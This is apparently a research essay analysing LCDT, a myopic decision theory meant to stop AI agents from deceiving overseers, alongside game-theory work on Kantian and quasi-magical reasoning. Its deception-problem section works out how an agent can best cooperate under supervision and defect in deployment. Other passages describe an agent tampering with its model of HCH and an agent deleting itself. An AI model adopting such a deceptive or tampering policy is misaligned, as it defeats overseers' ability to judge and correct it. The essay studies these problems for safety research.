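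In both versions of the approval problem, the agent chooses between two actions and gets 1 for the one a human wants. In the first version, a mechanical comparison between the agent's output and the wanted action determines the result. No other agent is on the path from its action to its score, so the LCDT agent does what the human wants. In the second version, the human looks at the output and approves or disapproves. The LCDT agent cuts the arrow to the human, so both actions get the same score and it is indifferent between them. The adviser would also be indifferent if it cared only about approval, since both reports would score 10p. It sends the plain report only because quality affects its utility through a path that doesn't include the reader.

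Human approval plays the opposite role in a later form of myopia, a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. David Lindner explains in an interview with Filan (2025) that each action has to do well by a human's judgement of whether it is good.

Holtman extended the point to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect rewards. If a human gives the rewards, every policy looks equally good to an LCDT agent, so the agent is useless. If a sensor provides them, the agent may perform very well, and it has less incentive to manipulate any people nearby. So an LCDT agent can do more than imitate, but its task needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on someone's decision.

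Several of the problems also have a version where the agent can first change its own algorithm. A CDT agent usually has no reason to do so, since it would already choose the best available action. The exception involves HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealised human who answers questions by consulting copies of the same human, who can consult further copies in turn. The agent contains a model of HCH and gets utility for giving the answer that HCH would give. A CDT agent that can modify itself will tamper with this model, for example by making HCH always give the same answer, which is easy to match.

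An LCDT agent cuts every arrow leaving the self-modification node, because they all lead to decisions, so it expects neither benefit nor harm from any modification. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent will do whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. This is a plausible assumption about how the agent breaks ties, but it isn't part of LCDT.

### The deception problem

The last test problem is the closest to what Shimi and Hubinger feared. An agent passes through N training steps, each with an overseer, and then through M deployment steps without one. It can't tell the steps apart and doesn't remember earlier ones. At each step it cooperates or defects. Defecting in training is worth 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment is worth 4. Cooperating takes the agent to the next step, and an agent that cooperates throughout gets 0. The ideal deceiver would cooperate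 throughout training and then defect. This agent can't tell when training has ended, but it can get part of the benefit by defecting at random with a well-chosen probability.

An LCDT agent always defects. In training, its act affects its utility only through the overseer's decision. The agent ignores that effect, so it is indifferent between its options. In deployment, defecting yields the payoff of 4 directly. The agent doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment, but any chance of being in deployment makes defecting better. It therefore defects at the first training step, in front of an overseer.

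Shimi and Hubinger contrast this with a CDT agent, which they think would defect only some of the time and so might get through training. They note that their problem is a version of the absent-minded driver and quote a defection probability of 1/3 for N = M = 1. In the original problem, as Arbital's *absentminded driver* sets it out, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the first has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. A driver who leaves with probability e at each exit can expect

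4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e²

which is highest at e = 1/3. But the deception problem has different payoffs, namely 1, 4 and 0. An agent that defects with probability d at each step can expect

d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d²

which is highest at d = 5/8. The figure of 1/3 seems to belong to the original driver.

The calculation extends to any number of training steps N and later steps M. Let c = 1 − d be the probability of cooperating at each step. The agent defects during training with probability 1 − cᴺ, and this outcome is worth 1. It gets through training and defects later with probability cᴺ(1 − cᴹ), and this outcome is worth 4. The expected value is therefore 1 + 3cᴺ − 4cᴺ⁺ᴹ, which is highest when cᴹ = 3N / (4(N + M)).

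| Training steps | Deployment steps | Best probability of defecting at each step | Chance of getting through training | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 3.08 |

With these payoffs, the defection probability falls towards 0 when M is much larger than N, the only case in which Shimi and Hubinger saw a reason for it to approach 1. An agent with a hundred deployment steps ahead of it can defect with low probability at each step and still almost certainly defect before the end. With one training step and a hundred deployment steps, the agent gets past the overseer 95% of the time, and when it does, it goes on to defect more than 99% of the time.

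The correction helps their argument. The best probability is never above 5/8 for any N and M, so the best policy always leaves the agent some chance of passing training and defecting afterwards. An agent that always defects gets 1 in every row of the table, so an LCDT agent gives up most of the available utility when deployment is long.

All these figures are for an agent that fixes its policy in advance. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that it is harder to say what a CDT agent would choose on arriving at a step. Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced the driver in 1997, claimed that his reasoning on the road conflicts with the plan he made before setting out. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that the considerations differ at the two stages but deny any inconsistency. According to Arbital, causal decision theorists can reach the best policy only in a complicated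 way, and on some formulations of the theory they never reach it.

### Why anyone would want an agent that defects

In the discussion under the post, Hubinger explained that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not necessarily an aligned one, so an agent that defects under supervision is consistent with its aim. He wanted to guarantee "(defects in deployment) iff (defects in training)", where "iff" means "if and only if". Developers could then watch the agent in training, adjust it until it did the right thing, and trust it to keep doing so in deployment.

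One commenter worried that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger found this acceptable because the agent would delete itself in training, where developers could see the behaviour and correct it. LCDT isn't meant to solve the further problem of how they should correct it.

The guarantee is supposed to hold because the agent has no motive to hide anything. An ordinary agent that wants to do something its overseer would punish has a reason to wait until nobody is watching. An LCDT agent plans as if its overseer will react the same way whatever it does, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting. However, one commenter noted that it has no incentive to reveal anything either.

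In the deception problem, the LCDT agent defects in training only because it thinks it might be in deployment. If it recognised a training step, it would be indifferent and might happen to cooperate, but it would still defect in deployment. The developers would then have learned nothing from watching it, even though it wasn't trying to fool them. Removing the motive to hide is therefore not enough for the guarantee. Either the agent must be unable to tell training from deployment, or its act must affect its utility in training by some route that doesn't pass through the overseer. Training must also include the same opportunities for harm as deployment, because otherwise the developers can't see what the agent would do with them.

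### The variants they dropped

Shimi and Hubinger planned to present many myopic decision theories but recommended only this one. The alternatives show what the exact placement of the cuts achieves.

The most natural alternative is to cut less. An agent using LCDT[N] cuts a path only after it has passed through N other decision nodes, so LCDT[0] is LCDT, and CDT is the limit as N grows. Even N = 1 is too permissive to be a useful compromise. The reader is the first other agent on the adviser's path, so an adviser using LCDT[1] would keep its arrow to the reader and flatter them. In the test problems, an LCDT[1] agent deceives in iterated imitation, and it doesn't always defect in the deception problem because it considers its effect on the overseer. It also modifies itself wherever it can, except in the simple imitation problem.

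Unlike LCDT, symmetric CDT also deletes the arrows between other agents, as if the agent expected everyone else to use LCDT too. This makes no difference when there is only one reader. But the members of HCH work by asking each other questions and using the answers, so an agent that deleted those arrows couldn't predict what HCH would say. An LCDT agent keeps them because they don't lie on any path from its own decision.

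The other two variants are pessimistic. A "Nash LCDT" agent cuts the same arrows as an LCDT agent and then assumes that the other agents will do whatever is worst for it. A "Nash CDT" agent leaves the arrows in place, so the others can see what it does before choosing the most harmful response. In either case the adviser would assume that the reader never approves, score the reports at 3 and 1, and send the plain one. The pessimism causes problems in other cases. In the approval problem with a human, for example, a Nash LCDT agent expects the least possible utility from every action, so it is indifferent between them. Shimi and Hubinger also doubted that such paranoid agents would get much done.

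### What LCDT costs

An LCDT agent can't plan to get a door opened by asking a human, because in its planning model the request has no effect on whether the human opens it. Shimi and Hubinger give this example themselves. The limitation is serious, since most useful work involves getting other people to do something or at least telling them something they will act on.

Their answer is to use LCDT agents as simulators, especially of HCH, which is meant to represent a person's judgement after as much reflection and help as the person could want. If HCH is wise and well-intentioned, a system that reliably gives its answers will be too. An LCDT agent can do this because its utility depends on how far its answer differs from HCH's, and it can reduce the difference by changing its own answer, without acting through any other agent. Changing HCH would also reduce the difference, but the agent's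 causal model leaves out any effect of its decision on HCH. An ordinary agent with the same goal might try to make its subject easier to predict. Hubinger therefore saw LCDT as a way to put a lot of optimisation into simulating something efficiently without giving the simulator a reason to interfere with it.

The simulated human may be thinking years ahead, and the simulator has to follow that thinking to predict the answer. In the discussion, the defence was that the simulator has no stake in the plans it is tracing and only wants to know what the human would say next. If the simulated process is deceptive, the answers will be deceptive too, although the simulator would have no motive to conceal how it arrived at them. (A commenter doubted that an LCDT agent could run such a simulation efficiently without creating agents inside it, which it would then be unable to adjust.)

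LCDT also depends on decision nodes being marked correctly. Shimi and Hubinger concede that it loses all its guarantees otherwise. Suppose the adviser's graph replaces the node for the reader's decision with a chain of physical events: light from the page reaches an eye, signals pass along nerves, and a finger presses a button. None of these events is a decision, so the adviser finds no arrow to cut. It calculates that flattery leads to a button press 90% of the time, scores it at 10, and sends the flattering report. The adviser has the same utility function, decision theory and predictive accuracy as before, but it flatters because its graph describes the reader in more detail.

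A graph can also be too coarse. Holtman pointed out that many models use a single node for a large part of the agent's surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Marking that node as a decision makes the agent ignore its effects on the vases, while leaving it unmarked gives the people no protection. He suggested splitting such nodes where possible, and thought that even imperfect marking would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

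Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a system would learn to mark agents by itself, because agency may be a natural category for anything that models the world. Large language models, for example, have to predict a great deal of text about what people want and do. They also suggested training a system to copy the human habit of treating things as agents. People tend to see agents where there are none, so a system that copied them would mark too many things. That would be safer than marking too few, but each unnecessary mark would leave the system with less of the world that it can deliberately act on.

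## Players who reason as if others' choices followed their own

LCDT leaves out real causal arrows from an agent's act to other agents' decisions. Economists and psychologists have studied people who seem to make the opposite change, choosing as if their act influenced someone else's when it can't. They took up the subject because people often cooperate where standard game theory predicts that nobody will. Some researchers explain this cooperation by what people value and others by how people reason about influence, and the two explanations often predict the same choices.

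The standard prediction relies on Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In the earlier two-prisoner example, each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, although each would prefer that both stay silent.

### Kantian equilibrium

John Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, keeps the prisoners selfish but changes how they choose. Each chooses the act she would most like both of them to do. She gets 1 year if both stay silent and 5 if both confess, so she stays silent. Roemer calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act as one could want everyone to act. If V(a, b) is a player's payoff when she does a and the other player does b, a Nash player picks a to maximise V(a, b) with b held fixed, while a Kantian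 picks a to maximise V(a, a).

The Kantian's planning model therefore has an extra arrow that makes her partner copy whatever she does. Her calculation leaves out the prison terms for when only one confesses (0 years for the confessor and 8 for the other), because in that model nobody confesses alone. Roemer treats the copying as a thought experiment and doesn't claim that she believes it happens.

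A Kantian doesn't always cooperate fully. Suppose the prisoners get 2 years each if both stay silent and 2.5 each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets 3. If they can randomise, a Kantian asks what probability of silence she would like both of them to use. Roemer's formula gives two-thirds. The average sentence is then about 1.83 years, slightly less than the 2 years for certain silence, because each prisoner has some chance of going free.

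Players who differ from one another may not agree on a single amount they would like everyone to choose. Roemer then has each player ask whether she would like everyone to scale their amounts up or down by the same factor. If nobody would, the amounts form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium.

Roemer applies the theory to an experiment by Walker and Ostrom in which eight people could invest tokens in a shared resource. If the group invested X tokens in total, each token earned 0.23 − 0.0025X, compared with 0.05 in a safe account. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone invests 8 tokens and earns 0.16 more than the account would have paid. In the Kantian equilibrium, everyone invests 4.5 tokens and earns 0.405 more, although the actual experiment only allowed whole tokens. If the others kept investing 4.5 tokens, a player who invested 5.5 would raise her own gain to about 0.48. A Kantian doesn't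 invest the extra token, because she wouldn't want everyone to increase their investment in the same proportion.

Roemer doubts that many people reason this way regardless of what others do. He thinks that many are conditional Kantians, who reason this way only if they trust that enough others will too. This trust is an ordinary forecast, so a conditional Kantian uses her real beliefs about other people to decide whether to reason as if they would copy her. Roemer calls people who need no such assurance "saints", and suspects that nearly every successful case of Kantian cooperation began with a few of them.

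### Roemer's reasons for leaving preferences alone

Economists usually explain cooperation in one of two ways, and Roemer objects to both. The first is that people cooperate because others will punish them if they don't. But punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff, so selfish people will only do it if others would punish them for failing to, and those others need the same threat. If the game has a last stage, nobody punishes anyone in it, so the threats at all the earlier stages are not credible either. The explanation therefore needs a game with infinitely many stages, which Roemer compares to the epicycles astronomers added to save Ptolemy's system.

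The other explanation adds something to people's preferences, such as a sense of fairness or a "warm glow" from doing one's part. Roemer accepts that people have these feelings but thinks they are by-products. He enjoys a warm glow when he helps his child succeed, but he didn't help in order to get it. He thinks a cheat offends our sense of fairness because the cheat isn't doing what we all should do, so the Kantian way of reasoning explains the feeling. He also considers Kantian reasoning less demanding than altruism, since a prisoner can reason this way without caring how long her partner spends in jail.

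This argument from simplicity is only as good as the evidence that people do reason this way. Roemer cites a trust game that Cox, Ostrom and colleagues ran with 34 pairs of students. One player could send the other any part of an initial sum, the amount sent was increased before it arrived, and the receiver could then return as much as he liked. A Kantian who doesn't yet know her role would want the sender to send everything and the receiver to return half of the total. Eleven senders sent everything, but only three of their partners returned the Kantian share. Roemer counts the eleven senders as probable Kantians, but a selfish sender who expected to get back more than she sent would also send everything. The three receivers are better evidence, because they had nothing further to gain from being generous.

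Roemer also asks whether it can be irrational to cooperate if cooperation would make everyone better off. He anticipates the reply that a prisoner chooses only her own act, not whether both stay silent or both confess, and that confessing is better for her whatever her partner does. He responds that if evolution has given us the ability to optimise in the Kantian way, it may not be useful to call it irrational. But an ability can evolve and still lead to a bad choice in a particular case. It also isn't clear that this one would evolve in general. According to *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, Kantians do better than Nash players only if they can identify whom they are playing against, and otherwise natural selection favours the Nash players.

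Other economists have objected to details of the theory. Grillo (2026) complains that existing theories of this kind don't guarantee that everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium, and proposes one that does. When players differ, an efficient outcome can still leave somebody worse off than in that equilibrium. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, point out that all Kantians evaluate their options in the same way, so the theory has trouble explaining why some people cooperate in a symmetric game and others don't.

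### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, obtain similar behaviour by changing preferences. If π(a, b) is the material payoff from doing a when the other player does b, their *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − k) × π(a, b) + k × π(a, a)

where k is a number from 0 to 1. At k = 0 this is an ordinary selfish player. At k = 1 it is *homo kantiensis*, who does whatever would be best if everyone did it. In between, a player cares partly about her actual payoff and partly about what the payoff would be if both players did as she does.

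The table gives the scores for the prisoners, with each year in prison counting as −1.

| Player | If the partner stays silent | If the partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (k = 0) | Silence −1, confession 0 | Silence −8, confession −5 |
| *Homo moralis*, k = 0.3 | Silence −1, confession −1.5 | Silence −5.9, confession −5 |
| *Homo moralis*, k = 0.5 | Silence −1, confession −2.5 | Silence −4.5, confession −5 |
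| Kantian (k = 1) | Silence −1, confession −5 | Silence −1, confession −5 |

At k = 1 the formula reduces to π(a, a), which is what Roemer's simple Kantian maximises. The same number can therefore be a selfish payoff calculated with an extra causal arrow from the player's choice to the partner's, or a moral payoff calculated with the correct arrows. Asking the two kinds of player for forecasts wouldn't distinguish them either, since both can know that the partner decides independently.

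They differ at intermediate values of k. With k = 0.3, a prisoner stays silent if she thinks the chance that her partner will too is above about 64%, and otherwise confesses. She resembles a conditional Kantian, but her threshold depends on the stakes. If the police add a reward worth 2 years of freedom for confessing alone, confessing against a silent partner scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.1. This beats the −1 for silence, so she confesses even if she is certain that her partner won't. A Kantian who trusts her partner still stays silent, because neither prisoner gets the reward if both stay silent or both confess.

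Roemer has a theorem that might seem to favour his approach. He considers two people who share what they produce in proportion to their work, as fishers do when each keeps their own catch. He proves that no single rule for turning their selfish utility functions into altruistic ones would, in all such economies, lead Nash players with the new functions to the same outcome as Kantians with the old ones. Some rules do work in special cases. If each person's utility is fish minus the disutility of effort, for example, it is enough for both to maximise the sum of their utilities. This also works when the two have identical preferences and settle on the symmetric equilibrium, so Roemer concedes that experiments that give everyone the same preferences can't be used to distinguish Kantian reasoning from altruism.

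But the theorem only covers new utility functions that depend on how well off the two people actually end up. *Homo moralis* also cares about the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does, so Roemer's proof doesn't apply to her.

Alger and Weibull give an evolutionary argument for putting the change into preferences rather than beliefs. They show that *homo moralis* is evolutionarily stable even when people can't observe each other's preferences. The stable value of k equals the degree to which people tend to meet others of their own type. If people meet at random, k is 0 and selfishness is stable, which fits the finding that unrecognised Kantians lose out. If people tend to meet their own type, cooperators do meet cooperators more often, although no one's act causes her partner's. Natural selection could in principle have produced the same choices through a false belief in influence,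 and the formula would look the same.

### Quasi-magical thinking

Some people act as if they had influence they lack. Daley and Sadowski describe an experiment by Langer in which people bet more on a coin about to be flipped than on one already flipped but still hidden. Arad describes a medical test by Quattrone and Tversky in which participants chose actions that would produce a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although these actions could not affect their health.

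Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, looked for something similar in the prisoner's dilemma. Their subjects played a number of games, only a few of which were prisoner's dilemmas. Sometimes a subject had to choose without knowing what the opponent had done, and sometimes she found out first. As Daley and Sadowski report the results:

| What the subject knew | Share who cooperated |
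|---|---|
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |
| The opponent had cooperated | About 15% |
| The opponent had defected | Almost none |

Many subjects defected when they knew the opponent's choice, whether it was to cooperate or defect, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer to a question should also make it before learning the answer. It is also the opposite of what reciprocity predicts, since people who want to return a favour should cooperate most when they know they have received one.

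*Homo moralis* with a fixed k can't explain the pattern either. When such a player doesn't know the other's choice, her advantage from cooperating is a weighted average of what it would be if she knew the other would cooperate and what it would be if she knew the other would defect. If she prefers to defect in both of those cases, she must also prefer to defect when she doesn't know. But the results make sense if people act as though they could influence a choice they don't yet know, and stop once they learn it. Shafir and Tversky called this thinking "quasi-magical" because people may act as if they had such an influence without really believing it. In other words, they may accept the influence as a premise for choosing.

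*The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, by the same two psychologists, offers a different explanation of such reversals, one that doesn't assume players believe they influence others' choices. A person may have one good reason for an act if an event happens and another if it doesn't. When she doesn't know which is the case, she may have no clear reason for the act and choose something else. A subject might defect against a known cooperator to exploit him and against a known defector to protect herself, yet hesitate to defect when she doesn't know which she faces.

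Later experiments give some support to each side. In 1998, Morris and colleagues varied the order of moves without telling the second player what the first had done. People cooperated more when they moved first. A lack of clear reasons can't easily explain this, because neither player knew the other's choice. The result does fit the idea that people think they can influence only choices that someone has yet to make. It also counts against evidential reasoning, since a similar person's choice is equally good evidence whenever she makes it. But Clark and Sefton found in 2001 that the original result could reverse when people played the dilemma repeatedly. Daley and Sadowski suggest that repetition may make people think more about reciprocity. If so, quasi-magical thinking is a habit that people show only in some settings.

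### Daley and Sadowski's theorem

Daley and Sadowski turned the idea into a model that one can test from choices alone. Each player has a degree of magical thinking, α, between 0 and 1. She scores an act a as if her opponent will match it with probability α and will otherwise choose independently:

α × (payoff if both do a) + (1 − α) × (expected payoff of a against an independent opponent)

Their theorem starts from data about a finite group of players, namely which act each player prefers in every possible one-shot prisoner's dilemma. To compare games, they rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. They write x for what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and y for what she gains by defecting against a defector. For the original two prisoners, x is 0.25 and y is 0.75. The theorem uses five conditions:

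- Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, changes nobody's choice.
- As x and y change gradually, nobody jumps from strictly preferring one act to strictly preferring the other.
- Someone who is willing to defect strictly prefers to defect once x or y goes up.
- Someone who strictly prefers the same act in two games also prefers it in any game whose x and y lie on the straight line between theirs.
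- If one player starts defecting at lower incentives than another, her choice is also the more sensitive to x relative to y.

Daley and Sadowski prove that the data meet all five conditions if and only if the model can reproduce the data. To do so, it must be possible to assign each player an α, and all players a shared view of how α varies in the population, so that every player's choices are best by her own scores. The shared distribution must also satisfy a technical condition, which ensures that each game has only one equilibrium. The data determine each player's α uniquely. It is easiest to measure in games where x = y, because the gain from defecting is then the same whatever the opponent does. A player with degree α switches from cooperating to defecting when x reaches α / (1 − α), so someone who switches at x = 0.25 has an α of 0.2.

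The model can imply surprisingly high values of α. Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which cooperation fell from 60% when x and y were both 0.25 to 23% when x was 4 and y was 1. If the model is right and players correctly expect these rates, 60% of them have an α above 0.2 and 23% have an α above about 0.63. On a literal reading, nearly a quarter of the players would think it more likely than not that an anonymous stranger's choice will follow theirs. It seems more plausible that they give this much weight to what would happen if everyone did the same.

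The theorem can't settle which of these is true, because the model has the same formula as *homo moralis*, with α in place of k. (Daley and Sadowski don't draw this comparison.) Any choices that meet the five conditions therefore fit both a selfish player who is wrong about her influence and a moral player who is right about it. The weight α is unique if the model holds, but it could still be either a probability or a value. Daley and Sadowski say only that players behave "as if" they had such expectations. They treat magical thinking as an error, but they present this as their own interpretation and note that an evidential decision theorist would make the same choices in these games.

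The theorem does rule out some explanations based on values. In the supplement to their paper, Daley and Sadowski show that standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity make different predictions. For example, an altruist who is sure that her opponent will defect becomes keener to cooperate as x goes up, because her opponent then gains more from exploiting her. This violates the third condition.

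They also argue against a simple warm glow. To match their model, the pleasure of cooperating would have to grow with the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection but not depend on x or y, which they find odd. That pattern makes sense for *homo moralis*, who compares what would happen if both cooperated with what would happen if both defected, so the objection doesn't count against her. The best evidence for a belief in influence comes from the experiments on timing, which the theorem doesn't cover.

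In several studies that Daley and Sadowski cite, people who defected were more likely to predict that their opponents would defect. This would be expected if people believed that their opponents' choices followed their own, but also if pessimists defect and optimists cooperate, or if people assume that others are like them. A better test would ask each player to predict what her opponent will do if she cooperates and what he will do if she defects. Someone who believes that her choice influences his should give different answers, while a Kantian or a *homo moralis* can give the same answer twice and still cooperate.

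## Putting the restriction into the utility function instead

If LCDT's missing arrow expresses a value, as lhc suggested, the agent knows that it can influence other people but doesn't care about results it gets through them. lhc compares it to a person who wants to do the right thing, but not if it involves killing babies. The comparison is imperfect, as lhc suspected, because an LCDT agent doesn't refuse any acts the way that person does. It will talk to people if it enjoys talking, but it doesn't count anything the listeners then do as a reason to talk.

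The agent would therefore have to disregard some of an act's effects as a matter of value. Making this precise requires writing down a utility function that leads an agent with a true causal model to make the same choices as LCDT.

### Any choice rule maximises something

The restriction is easy to put into the utility function if utility may depend on the act itself. The function assigns 1 to whatever act the rule selects in each situation and 0 to every other act. An agent with this utility function follows the rule whatever it believes about the consequences. This works for LCDT, but it works equally well for any other rule, such as an adviser's rule of always sending the report whose title comes first in the alphabet.

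So an LCDT agent does maximise the expected value of something, but we learn almost nothing from that. The defender needs a utility function that we can state before seeing the agent's choices and then apply to new cases. The original adviser has one, which counts quality and ignores approval. The plain report then scores 3 and the flattering one 1, the same 2-point gap as under LCDT. But this works only because, under LCDT, approval adds the same amount to both scores. When approval is worth 13 for a flattering report and 10 for a plain one, LCDT's choice depends on the adviser's prior over its own action, which a utility function that ignores approval can't reproduce.

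### Opening a door

The door example from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* shows why the utility function can't depend only on outcomes. An agent assigns utility 1 to an open door and 0 to a closed one. It can push the door, which always works, or ask a person nearby, who opens the door if asked and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent knows all this.

Both acts are certain to lead to an open door. An agent with a true causal model and a utility function that depends only on outcomes must therefore be indifferent between them, whatever utility it assigns to an open door.

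Suppose an LCDT agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to asking. In its planning model, the person opens the door half the time whatever the agent does, so asking scores 1/2, while pushing scores 1. The agent would accept a loss of up to 1/2 in utility to push instead of asking, so no outcome-only utility function can represent its choices.

To match LCDT, the utility function has to compare what the person does with what the person would have done if the agent had acted differently. Describing the outcomes in more detail, with a utility of 1 for a door the agent opened and 1/2 for a door somebody else opened, gives the right scores here but the wrong ones elsewhere. Suppose the person is going to open the door anyway, and the agent can either wait or lose 0.1 utility by pushing first. The LCDT agent waits, because waiting scores 1 and pushing 0.9. An agent with the more detailed utility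 function scores waiting at 1/2, so it pushes first. It prefers that other people not open doors, and the LCDT agent has no such preference.

### What choices can reveal

If such a utility function exists, an observer may be unable to tell it from a false belief. Take the adviser that plans with a 0.5 chance of approval for flattery instead of the true 0.9. Suppose that we put the 0.9 back and reduce the value of approval won by flattery from 10 to 10 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 5.56. The flattering report then scores 1 + 0.9 × 5.56 = 6, exactly as before. More generally, an agent can replace a false probability with the true one if it multiplies the utility of the outcome by the false probability and divides by the true one. (This fails if the agent believes that an outcome in its planning model is impossible, since it would have to divide by zero.)

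Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the general point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). Expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so an observer who sees only choices can move a factor from one to the other. To determine the probabilities, the observer has to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world.

This weakens the test with the betting ticket on a reader's approval. Buying the ticket seemed to show that the adviser believes the 0.9 probability. But an adviser that believed 0.5 would place exactly the same bets if money were worth 1.8 to it when readers approve and 0.2 when they don't. Valuing money that way would be peculiar, so the ordinary explanation is more plausible, but that judgement rests on our assumptions about the value of money and not on the adviser's choice.

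Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, work out when preferences do determine a causal model. Their agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". They infer its beliefs from whether it is indifferent to adding a further intervention. Suppose a central bank cares about unemployment but is indifferent between raising interest rates and raising them while also fixing unemployment at 6%. It presumably thinks that higher rates would bring unemployment to 6% anyway.

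Their main theorem uses five conditions on the agent's preferences:

- If two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions overall in every state, the agent can't consistently prefer one list to the other.
- The agent is uncertain only about the external circumstances, not about the causal rules.
- Every intervention leads to some definite value for each other variable.
- Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
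- Causal influence never runs in a circle.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility with some causal model, some probabilities for the external circumstances and some utility function. The causal model is unique, at least for circumstances the agent doesn't disregard, if and only if the third condition holds in a stronger form, in which the agent's preferences pick out exactly one value. The stronger form fails when the agent doesn't care about a variable. A bank that doesn't care about unemployment would be indifferent between fixing it at 6% and at 9%, so nobody could learn from its preferences how it thinks higher interest rates affect unemployment.

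Applied to three advisers that all send the plain report, Halpern and Piermont's method gives mixed results:

- The first adviser cares only about quality.
- The second values approval at 10 but plans without the arrow from Report to Approval.
- The third plans with the arrow but gives its report no credit for approval that the report brings about.

Suppose we offer each of the three advisers a device that mechanically fixes the reader's verdict. The first adviser doesn't care how we set it, while the other two want it set to "approve". So we can use preferences over interventions to distinguish an adviser that has no interest in approval from one that ignores its influence over approval, even though both send the same reports.

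Halpern and Piermont's method can't distinguish the second adviser from the third. It attaches utility to the final values of the variables, so their agent can't care whether approval came from a report or from a device. Anyone applying the method to the third adviser would conclude that it doesn't believe in the arrow. The theorem separates belief from value only by ruling out the kind of value LCDT's defender has in mind.

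### Counting only some of an act's effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines such a value exactly. Its example is a system that recommends articles and could get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. The system's designers can't easily penalise this, because they would have to say which tastes users should have.

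They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. It may be hard to specify a reward because there is no proper ranking of the possibilities, as with people's political opinions, or because the designers don't trust themselves to describe one. In other cases a penalty would be unenforceable, for instance if the agent could alter the mechanism that imposes it. The law may also forbid rewarding an agent for influencing something such as a market price. Their solution is to let the agent keep its original reward but remove any reason to influence the delicate part. They do this in four steps:

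1. Choose a default act.
2. Use the true causal model to find what the delicate variables would be if the agent did the default act.
3. For each available act, calculate the utility with the delicate variables held at those values and everything else responding to the act.
4. Choose the act with the highest score.

If Z(d) stands for the delicate variables as they would be under the default act d, the path-specific objective for an act a is

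score(a) = E[U(a, Z(d))] − E[U(d, Z(d))]

The first term is the expected utility of doing a while the delicate variables behave as if the agent had done d. The second is the expected utility of the default, which is the same for every act and so never affects the choice. The formula follows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, in which a change of act reaches each variable along the chosen arrows, while the other arrows carry the values they would have carried under the default. Farquhar and colleagues drop every arrow through which the act could reach the delicate variables. Those variables therefore stay at Z(d), and the score measures what the act achieves by other routes.

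Suppose the reader's approval is the delicate variable and the default is the plain report. The reader would then approve half the time. The plain report has an expected utility of 3 + 5 = 8 and the flattering report has 1 + 5 = 6, so their path-specific scores are 0 and −2. If the default is the flattering report, the expected utilities are 12 and 10, and the plain report again scores 2 higher.

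These are the figures LCDT gives an adviser whose prior is certain of one report or the other. In the door example, asking has an expected utility of 0 if the default is to push and 1 if the default is to ask, while pushing has an expected utility of 1 under either default. Averaging the two cases equally gives LCDT's scores of 1/2 for asking and 1 for pushing. So in both problems, an LCDT agent behaves like a path-specific agent that draws its default act at random from LCDT's prior.

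The path-specific agent needs no false beliefs. It uses its true causal model to work out what the reader would do after the default report and what else its own report would change. Its score for flattery is a correct calculation of something it values, which answers the purist's objection that LCDT's scores aren't estimates of anything the agent expects. The agent maximises expected utility with its own credences, but its utility function now refers to an alternative that never happens.

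This objective is hard to measure because an experimenter can assign an act and observe everything that follows, but can't make one consequence respond to the act while another responds to the default. Suppose good recommendations bring users back more often, and more frequent visits change their tastes. To score a recommendation, we would need to know what would happen if users came back more often but their tastes developed as if they hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify these effects. A designer can compute them in a simulation or estimate them with further assumptions.

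They suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate variables would naturally develop. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designer trusts and record what happens to the variables. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how such variables usually change. The simplest method is to freeze them at their present values. Several earlier proposals are special cases. In one, a system learns a user's preferences once and judges its future recommendations by that frozen copy, which is the third method. Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal to maximise a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel is an earlier version of the whole idea, mostly for single decisions.

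### The barging and recommendation experiments

In the first of Farquhar and colleagues' two experiments, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the objective holds it at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated what each agent would have earned if a designer had thought to deduct 11 for pushing the person.

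| Agent | Reward | Reward with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random act at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

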